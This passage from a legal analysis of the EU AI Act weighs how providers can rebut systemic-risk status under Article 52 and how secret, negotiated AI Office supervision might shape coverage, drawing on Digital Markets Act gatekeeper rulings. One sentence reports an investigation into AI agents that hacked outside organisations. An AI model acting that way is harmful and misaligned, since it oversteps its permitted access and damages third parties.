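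The opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice, which had asked Biondi to cover only part of the appeal. The court appears not to have issued a final judgment as of early December 2026. If it follows the opinion, the EU's highest court will have endorsed the strict reading of "manifestly", and the Commission will surely cite the judgment in disputes over AI models.

### Courts on Messenger, Marketplace and iMessage

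The General Court took the same approach to Meta in a judgment of 3 June 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026), the Commission didn't have to investigate Messenger, because Meta's arguments hadn't manifestly called the presumption into question. The Commission could also count Messenger users who were on Facebook.

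Meta did win on Marketplace, its classified ads service, but on a different point. The dispute was over whether Marketplace connected businesses with consumers, which it had to do to count as the type of service the Commission said it was. The Commission had relied on data from the previous three years, but on 31 July 2023, five weeks before the decision, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, and the criterion the Commission used to identify business users no longer existed. The court annulled this part of the decision because the Commission had to judge the facts as they stood when it decided, and hadn't properly analysed the change.

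By then the victory had little practical value because, as RTÉ reported, the Commission had already ended Marketplace's designation in 2025, after the service fell below the user threshold. An AI provider can't escape its threshold this way, because a model's training compute never goes down, even if the model loses users.

Apple's case shows that a company that wins a rebuttal can also lose the chance to contest the rest of the decision. Apple had challenged the Commission's decisions on iMessage in court, although the Commission did not designate the service. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court declared those actions inadmissible on 8 July. They probably failed because the decision not to designate iMessage imposed no obligations on Apple. If the Commission accepted Tamarind's arguments but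 wrote in its reasons that synthetic data counted towards the total, Tamarind probably couldn't challenge that reasoning either, even if it mattered for its next model.

### A test without an investigation

The DMA and the AI Guidelines use the same phrase for different purposes. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question gets an investigation. To rebut the presumption without one, it apparently has to do more. ByteDance told the court that in other decisions the Commission had accepted rebuttals outright only where the arguments "clearly and comprehensively" showed that the company didn't meet the conditions.

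The AI Act does not provide for an investigation between the provider's arguments and the Commission's decision. Suppose Tamarind submits forecasts that make it highly plausible, though not certain, that its model will be well behind the best. Under the DMA, the Commission would open a five-month investigation to find out whether that was true. Under Article 52, it has to accept or reject the arguments. If it applies its Guidelines as written, Tamarind has met the standard and should win, with evidence that would only have led to an investigation in Bing's case. But the Commission could rely on the word "demonstrate" in Article 52(2) to require more.

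The lack of an investigation under the AI Act probably hurts providers with decent but incomplete evidence. Five of the twelve successful rebuttals under the DMA needed an investigation. Without one, the Commission would have had to decide them on the company's notification and its reply to preliminary views, and nobody knows how many it would have accepted. The Commission can informally ask an AI provider for more information, and no deadline prevents it from taking five months to decide. However, Tamarind would have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider while it waited, whereas Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for Bing during its investigation.

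The DMA's deadline of 45 working days also forced the Commission to reject, accept or investigate seven companies' notifications by early September 2023. If dozens of AI providers file arguments, Article 52 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to process them at a similar pace.

### User counts and forecasts

ByteDance could support its arguments with years of data about an existing service, while Tamarind has only forecasts. Forecasts are unlikely to succeed under Biondi's version of the test, because the Commission can usually find a weakness in them easily.

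Biondi's opinion could make this worse. According to Schrepel, Biondi holds that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification and can add nothing later, and Article 52(2) of the AI Act has similar wording. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the Commission could refuse to consider benchmark scores that Tamarind sends with its reply to the draft decision.

Tamarind would have two good answers. First, a platform has at least three years of history when it notifies, so a strict cut-off harms it far less than it would harm Tamarind. Second, in the Marketplace case the General Court annulled a decision because the Commission had ignored a change that happened after notification. That case was about the type of service, so it may not apply to rebuttals, but the Commission's duty to decide on current facts is a general principle.

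An AI provider has a better case than ByteDance had in one respect, because the AI Act's test is how a model compares with the leaders, whereas under the DMA being smaller than the leader is only one consideration among several. TikTok lost even though Facebook was twice its size. A model trained with 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the AI Act's threshold by about the same factor as TikTok exceeded the DMA's, but Grok 4 used about eighteen times as much compute as such a model. Even allowing for developers who use compute more efficiently, many models just above the threshold probably resemble Edge more than TikTok.

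### What an AI provider can expect

The courts will probably put the burden of proof on the provider, expect detailed evidence about its own model and overlook errors by the Commission that didn't affect the outcome. A provider that submits only mathematics scores to show that its model is generally weak can expect the same response as ByteDance got for its registered business accounts. The courts may be more lenient if a provider lacks data on its competitors' unreleased models, since demanding such data would come close to the "excessive or unrealistic steps" that the General Court ruled out.

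The Commission also doesn't seem to treat "exceptionally" as a cap on the number of successful rebuttals. In the first round, it declined to designate seven services because it thought they weren't important gateways, and nothing in the judgments required it to keep the number down. This is encouraging for providers whose models have clearly fallen behind.

We can predict very little from the twelve-to-two count because it comes from a handful of large companies with experienced lawyers, which fought mainly over their weakest services. The Commission also risked less by exempting Bing because Microsoft remained a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn. A small AI company may have only one model, so if the Commission wrongly accepts its arguments, the company has no systemic-risk duties left. Wrongly exempting a browser makes the market less competitive until the Commission designates it, whereas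 a wrongly exempted model could help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack before the Commission noticed. This is a good reason for the Commission to be stricter with AI companies than it was with Microsoft.

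## What the public can see, and the risk of negotiated coverage

The Commission's reasons for exempting iMessage from the Digital Markets Act are public, but there is no comparable public information for AI models. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the systemic-risk duties began to apply, there was no public record of which models they covered.

### Sixteen months without a list

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act sets no date for the first list. A search of the Commission's website, press coverage and parliamentary questions found no official list. It also found no reports of a provider notifying a model or contesting its status, or of the Commission accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments.

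The AI Office has been dealing with providers in private. According to the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has received information from providers since 2025 and discussed their safety practices with them. Mätzler reports that when the Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The Office must therefore have its own working list of these providers, because it had to decide who would get the extra questions.

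OpenAI's status as a systemic-risk provider became fairly clear by accident, though hardly anyone had doubted it. The Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that the company had filed an incident report, as Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German news article. The Act requires such reports only from systemic-risk providers. But the Commission wouldn't comment on the much more basic question of which model versions are available in the EU.

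Outside researchers therefore have to guess. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, checked whether providers had published the required summaries of their training content. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 summaries that it found and 20 that it thought were missing. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. AIAL reasoned that both pose systemic risk because they are large and among the leading models, and partly for that reason it plans to expect separate summaries in such cases. It is probably right about the risk, but the same reasoning wouldn't work for a middling model that was trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP.

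The lack of a list of systemic-risk models is a bigger problem for companies that modify other developers' models. If a company such as Sorrel doesn't know the original model's compute, it has to use the Commission's fallback limit, which is a hundred times as high for a systemic-risk model as for any other. Sorrel may not know which limit applies.

A possible innocent explanation for the delay is that a list based on notifications might have looked odd, because the grace period for older models might have left some well-known ones off it. The Commission could have explained those omissions in a footnote.

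### What keeps decisions out of sight

Article 52(6) makes the list subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This shouldn't be much of an obstacle to listing a model already on sale, because its name is public and an entry would reveal little more than that it used over 10^25 FLOP or that the Commission had designated it. Listing an unreleased model would reveal more. Tamarind has to notify the Commission in March 2027, before training starts, and if its model were listed that month, rivals would learn about a product that might be a year away. The Commission could wait until release to add it.

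Article 78 is broader, requiring the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, administrative proceedings and national security. Protecting these interests is a good reason to redact Tamarind's training methods from a published decision, but a poor reason to conceal that the decision exists.

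Article 52 leaves a larger gap by requiring the Commission to publish only the list. The Commission gives the provider its reasons for accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments. If it accepts the arguments, the model doesn't belong on the list. An outsider who couldn't find Tamarind's model there wouldn't know whether it had used less compute than expected, Tamarind had failed to notify the Commission, or the Commission had made an exception. The Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 doesn't require it to publish decisions either.

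Much of the contact between companies and the AI Office may never lead to a decision. In its Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) encourages providers to cooperate informally with the Office while they train their models. In its FAQ, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the "first tool of choice" and says that the Office will continue and, if anything, intensify them now that it has enforcement powers. This makes sense for safety, since officials can do more about a problem if they learn of it during training than after release. It also means that much of the supervision takes place in meetings.

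People in the EU can request Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on public access. The Commission normally has fifteen working days to answer. It can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The courts also let it presume that entire merger and state-aid files are confidential, and it isn't settled whether that presumption would extend to Article 52 files. Someone whose request fails twice can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the documents and recommend disclosure but can't order it.

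A search of AsktheEU, a website where people file such requests in public, found none about these decisions. People can also write to the Commission directly, so others may have made requests that way. A modest request would have the best chance of success, such as one for the number of notifications and the dates of any decisions, since neither reveals anything about a model.

### The AI Office's staff and its first requests

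In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. The two figures probably describe roughly the same people. If about 70 models are now above the threshold, the unit has about one official for every two models. These officials also deal with incidents, safety reports and the code of practice.

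According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the year before enforcement began. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

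Some companies cooperated more than others during that year. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official who said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training data summaries the Act already required.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". According to Cornelißen, they went to more than 30 providers. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, so the Office probably also wrote to many companies that have only the ordinary duties. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described two strands, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency.

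Accounts differ on which companies received the requests. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that they went mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the Office. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts could be true if the two strands had different recipients.

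If the Agence Europe account is right, some companies avoided a formal request, at least at first, because they were already talking to the Office. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, but a company that shares the same information in a meeting doesn't risk that fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report. So the Office will use its powers against large companies, at least after a serious and widely reported incident.

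### How coverage could become a matter of negotiation

There is no public evidence that any company has avoided systemic-risk status through negotiation. The concern comes from how the Commission makes these decisions. A small number of companies, some among the richest in the world, deal repeatedly with the same few dozen officials. The companies hold nearly all the evidence about their models, and no rival, customer or campaign group takes part in the procedure.

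The risk of negotiated coverage lies mainly with companies near the compute threshold. Tamarind's status could depend on a few judgement calls, whereas OpenAI could not persuade the AI Office that its best model is unremarkable.

Suppose Tamarind is training another model, and two reasonable methods of estimating its compute give results on either side of the threshold. Tamarind's engineers mention this in a call with the AI Office, and an official says that the lower estimate looks fine. Tamarind doesn't notify the Commission of the model, so it files no arguments and the Commission writes no decision whose reasons anyone could review. In the same call, the official asks whether the Office could test Tamarind's next model early, and Tamarind agrees. The call has settled whether the Act's strictest duties apply, and both sides got something they wanted, though neither did anything improper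 or would call this a bargain.

Formal decisions can also go wrong if nobody can compare them. Suppose a rival, Juniper, has a model with almost the same benchmark scores as Tamarind's. The Commission accepts Juniper's arguments in May and rejects Tamarind's in October. Tamarind would have a strong claim to equal treatment if it knew about Juniper's case, but it has a right to see only the file on its own case, and the Commission doesn't have to tell it about Juniper's.

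Negotiation could hurt a company as well as help it. A start-up that depends on the Office's goodwill might drop a good rebuttal, or agree to safety measures that the law doesn't require, because it can't afford a dispute. A large company can employ people full-time to deal with the Office. Flexibility negotiated in private therefore tends to favour the companies with the most lawyers, although the Commission presents many of the devices in its Guidelines as ways to reduce the burden on small companies.

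The Act provides for open negotiation over safety measures. Before the Commission orders a provider to reduce a risk, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which, as Cornelißen explains, the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding. The process ends in an enforceable decision. There is no equivalent process for deciding whether a model is covered, and a provider could combine the questions of coverage and safety measures by giving up its rebuttal in return for lighter expectations about what it has to do.

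### How far the safeguards reach

The best answer to the worry about evidence is the burden of proof, which Article 52 places on the provider. A company that holds all the information can usually gain by keeping quiet, but here the presumption stands unless the provider disproves it. The remaining risk is that the provider shows the Commission only the test results that make its model look least capable.

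The right to be heard, the duty to give reasons and review by the General Court protect a provider from arbitrary rejection. They offer much less protection against overly generous decisions, because a provider that wins has no reason to sue. A rival could sue, as Opera did over Edge, but only if it learned of the decision.

The scientific panel could question a generous decision, since it advises on classification and can send alerts. It has the expertise to do so. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members including Marius Hobbhahn, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the outside proposals for measuring models or on the code of practice. But it isn't clear that the AI Office would tell the panel about an accepted rebuttal, and all 60 members have signed declarations of confidentiality. The panel's special meeting in October 2026 was about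 loss of control and self-improving AI systems, so a mediocre model slightly over the threshold is unlikely to be high on its agenda.

Companies that build products on somebody else's model have had their own complaints channel since the summer of 2026. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must give their names and that the accused provider can see the file when it defends itself. A small software company might hesitate to report the supplier of the model its product depends on. The general complaints tool is open to everyone but excludes the duties of model providers, so competitors and campaign groups can't use it to complain about those duties.

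The downstream channel is also poorly suited to classification disputes. According to the Commission's page, it covers infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out duties of model providers but not the duty to notify in Article 52. A complainant would have to argue that the provider should have carried out the safety evaluations in Article 55. If the Commission had already accepted a rebuttal, it would answer that the provider had no such duty. Article 89(2) of the Act, however, lets downstream companies complain about any infringement of the regulation, so a company could rely on it to report a model that its provider never notified.

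A complaint gives an outsider a small part in the procedure, which is more than outsiders get under Article 52. If the complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without imposing one.

Employees are probably the more useful source. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people who work with a provider report it anonymously, and they are likely to know if a compute estimate was skewed in the provider's favor. In a July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission promises to treat reports through all its channels confidentially. That protects the people who report, but the public may never learn the outcome.

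An informal assurance also gives a provider limited protection, because an official's remark on a call wouldn't normally bind the Commission. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can fine a provider up to five years after an infringement, or after it ends if it is continuous. If Tamarind relied on the remark and a new head of unit took a stricter view in 2029, the company could still face a fine, although it would have a good case for a low one. A careful lawyer would tell Tamarind to get the answer in writing, which would at least create a document that others could request.

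The safeguards therefore work reasonably well against decisions that are too harsh, but poorly against those that are too lenient and hardly at all when an informal conversation takes the place of a decision.

### When case-by-case decisions are worth their cost

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the best-known economic analysis of this kind of choice. For Kaplow, the difference is that officials work out what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards, one case at a time. Rules take more work to write, but each case is then easier to decide, and people can find out more easily what they have to do. A rule is worth the effort if many similar cases will come up, while a standard is better for cases that are rare or very different from one another.

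Rebuttals under Article 52 could be either. Suppose the AI Office needs six person-months to decide one rebuttal from scratch. Suppose it could also publish criteria naming the benchmarks, testing method and comparison models, and that writing and updating them would take 40 person-months a year. Each rebuttal would then take only one person-month.

| Rebuttals a year | Case by case | With published criteria |
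|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 person-months | 45 person-months |
| 8 | 48 person-months | 48 person-months |
| 50 | 300 person-months | 90 person-months |

If the Office receives five rebuttals a year, it should decide each on its merits without setting criteria. Deciding fifty this way would occupy 25 people full-time, well over half of the safety unit's staff of about 40. The inputs to this estimate are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different for fifty separate inquiries to be a sensible use of the unit's staff.

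Nobody outside the Commission knows how many rebuttals to expect. Perhaps 50 models above the threshold are far enough behind the frontier to have a plausible case. Many of their providers won't submit a rebuttal, because they already have a safety team or prefer the code's lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. Still, reaching eight rebuttals a year doesn't seem hard.

Kaplow counts the costs of complying with the law, which also favor setting criteria in advance. Without criteria, each provider has to pay its own lawyers and engineers to guess which models the Commission will use for comparison. But a fixed test misclassifies some models, and the frontier moves so quickly that criteria from January may be a poor guide by December. If criteria last only six months, their benefits over that period have to justify the work of writing them.

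In Kaplow's analysis, a standard can become something like a rule once officials have applied it, because later parties can follow the first decision. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary". Even if that is true, the tenth assessment should be easier than the first for both the Office and the company. If the first nine are secret, only the Office benefits, and the next provider has to work out what "manifestly" means from scratch.

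### Proposals for more openness

Some proposals would give the Commission more information without giving the public any. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Officials working there every day would understand the models much better and be harder to mislead. But they would also get to know the company's staff very well, and outsiders already can't see into the relationship between the companies and the Commission.

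Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what a company means by "safe", which evaluation it treats as conclusive and when it stops testing. Companies could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. If the taxonomy were applied to rebuttals, outsiders could see whether Tamarind and Juniper had tested their models in comparable ways. They still couldn't see whether the Commission had drawn the same conclusion from the same results, so the taxonomy could complement published decisions but not replace them.

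Publishing decisions with the secrets removed would deal with the problem most directly. The Digital Markets Act requires this for gatekeeper decisions, and the Commission already has a workable procedure in its July 2026 regulation. In cases about fines, the Commission can ask a company to mark what the company considers secret, justify each claim and supply a version without the secrets. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume nothing is secret. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it gives the company at least a week to object before disclosing anything. Article 52 doesn't prevent the Commission from doing much the same with rebuttals, provided it respects Article 78.

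The Commission would need to redact very little of a typical decision. Suppose it published a one-page notice that it had accepted Tamarind's arguments on 1 October 2027, and that the model had used between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP and scored well below three named models on five named benchmarks. By then anyone could buy access to the model and run the benchmarks. Juniper could see how far behind the frontier a model has to be for such arguments to succeed, and AIAL could check the benchmark claim. If the model wasn't on sale yet, the Commission could delay the notice until it was.

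Annual figures would be even easier to publish. The Commission could report how many providers had notified a model, how many had contested its status, how many had succeeded and how long the process took. With so few companies, someone might guess which one had made a single successful challenge, but that would do little harm.

Published criteria for capability would take more work, though the European Commission could start from the scoring method in Hobbhahn and colleagues' report, one of the outside reports in its Joint Research Centre's collection. Companies can more easily tune their results to fall just below the threshold now, while they choose their own tests, than they could under published criteria, though such tuning is the usual objection to publishing them.

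A deadline for the Commission's answer is the proposal most likely to backfire. Providers would no longer face an open-ended wait, and any delay would be a visible breach. But if the Office had to answer each rebuttal within 45 working days, the limit in the Digital Markets Act, and ten arrived in the same month, it would have to reject good cases unread or accept weak ones. The second problem would be worse if missing the deadline meant automatic acceptance. A safer version would keep the provider's duties in place until the Commission decides, pause the deadline while it waits for test results, and require it to explain any overrun. The Commission could commit to this in its Guidelines now, and under the courts' case law on self-imposed rules it would then need a good reason to break that commitment.
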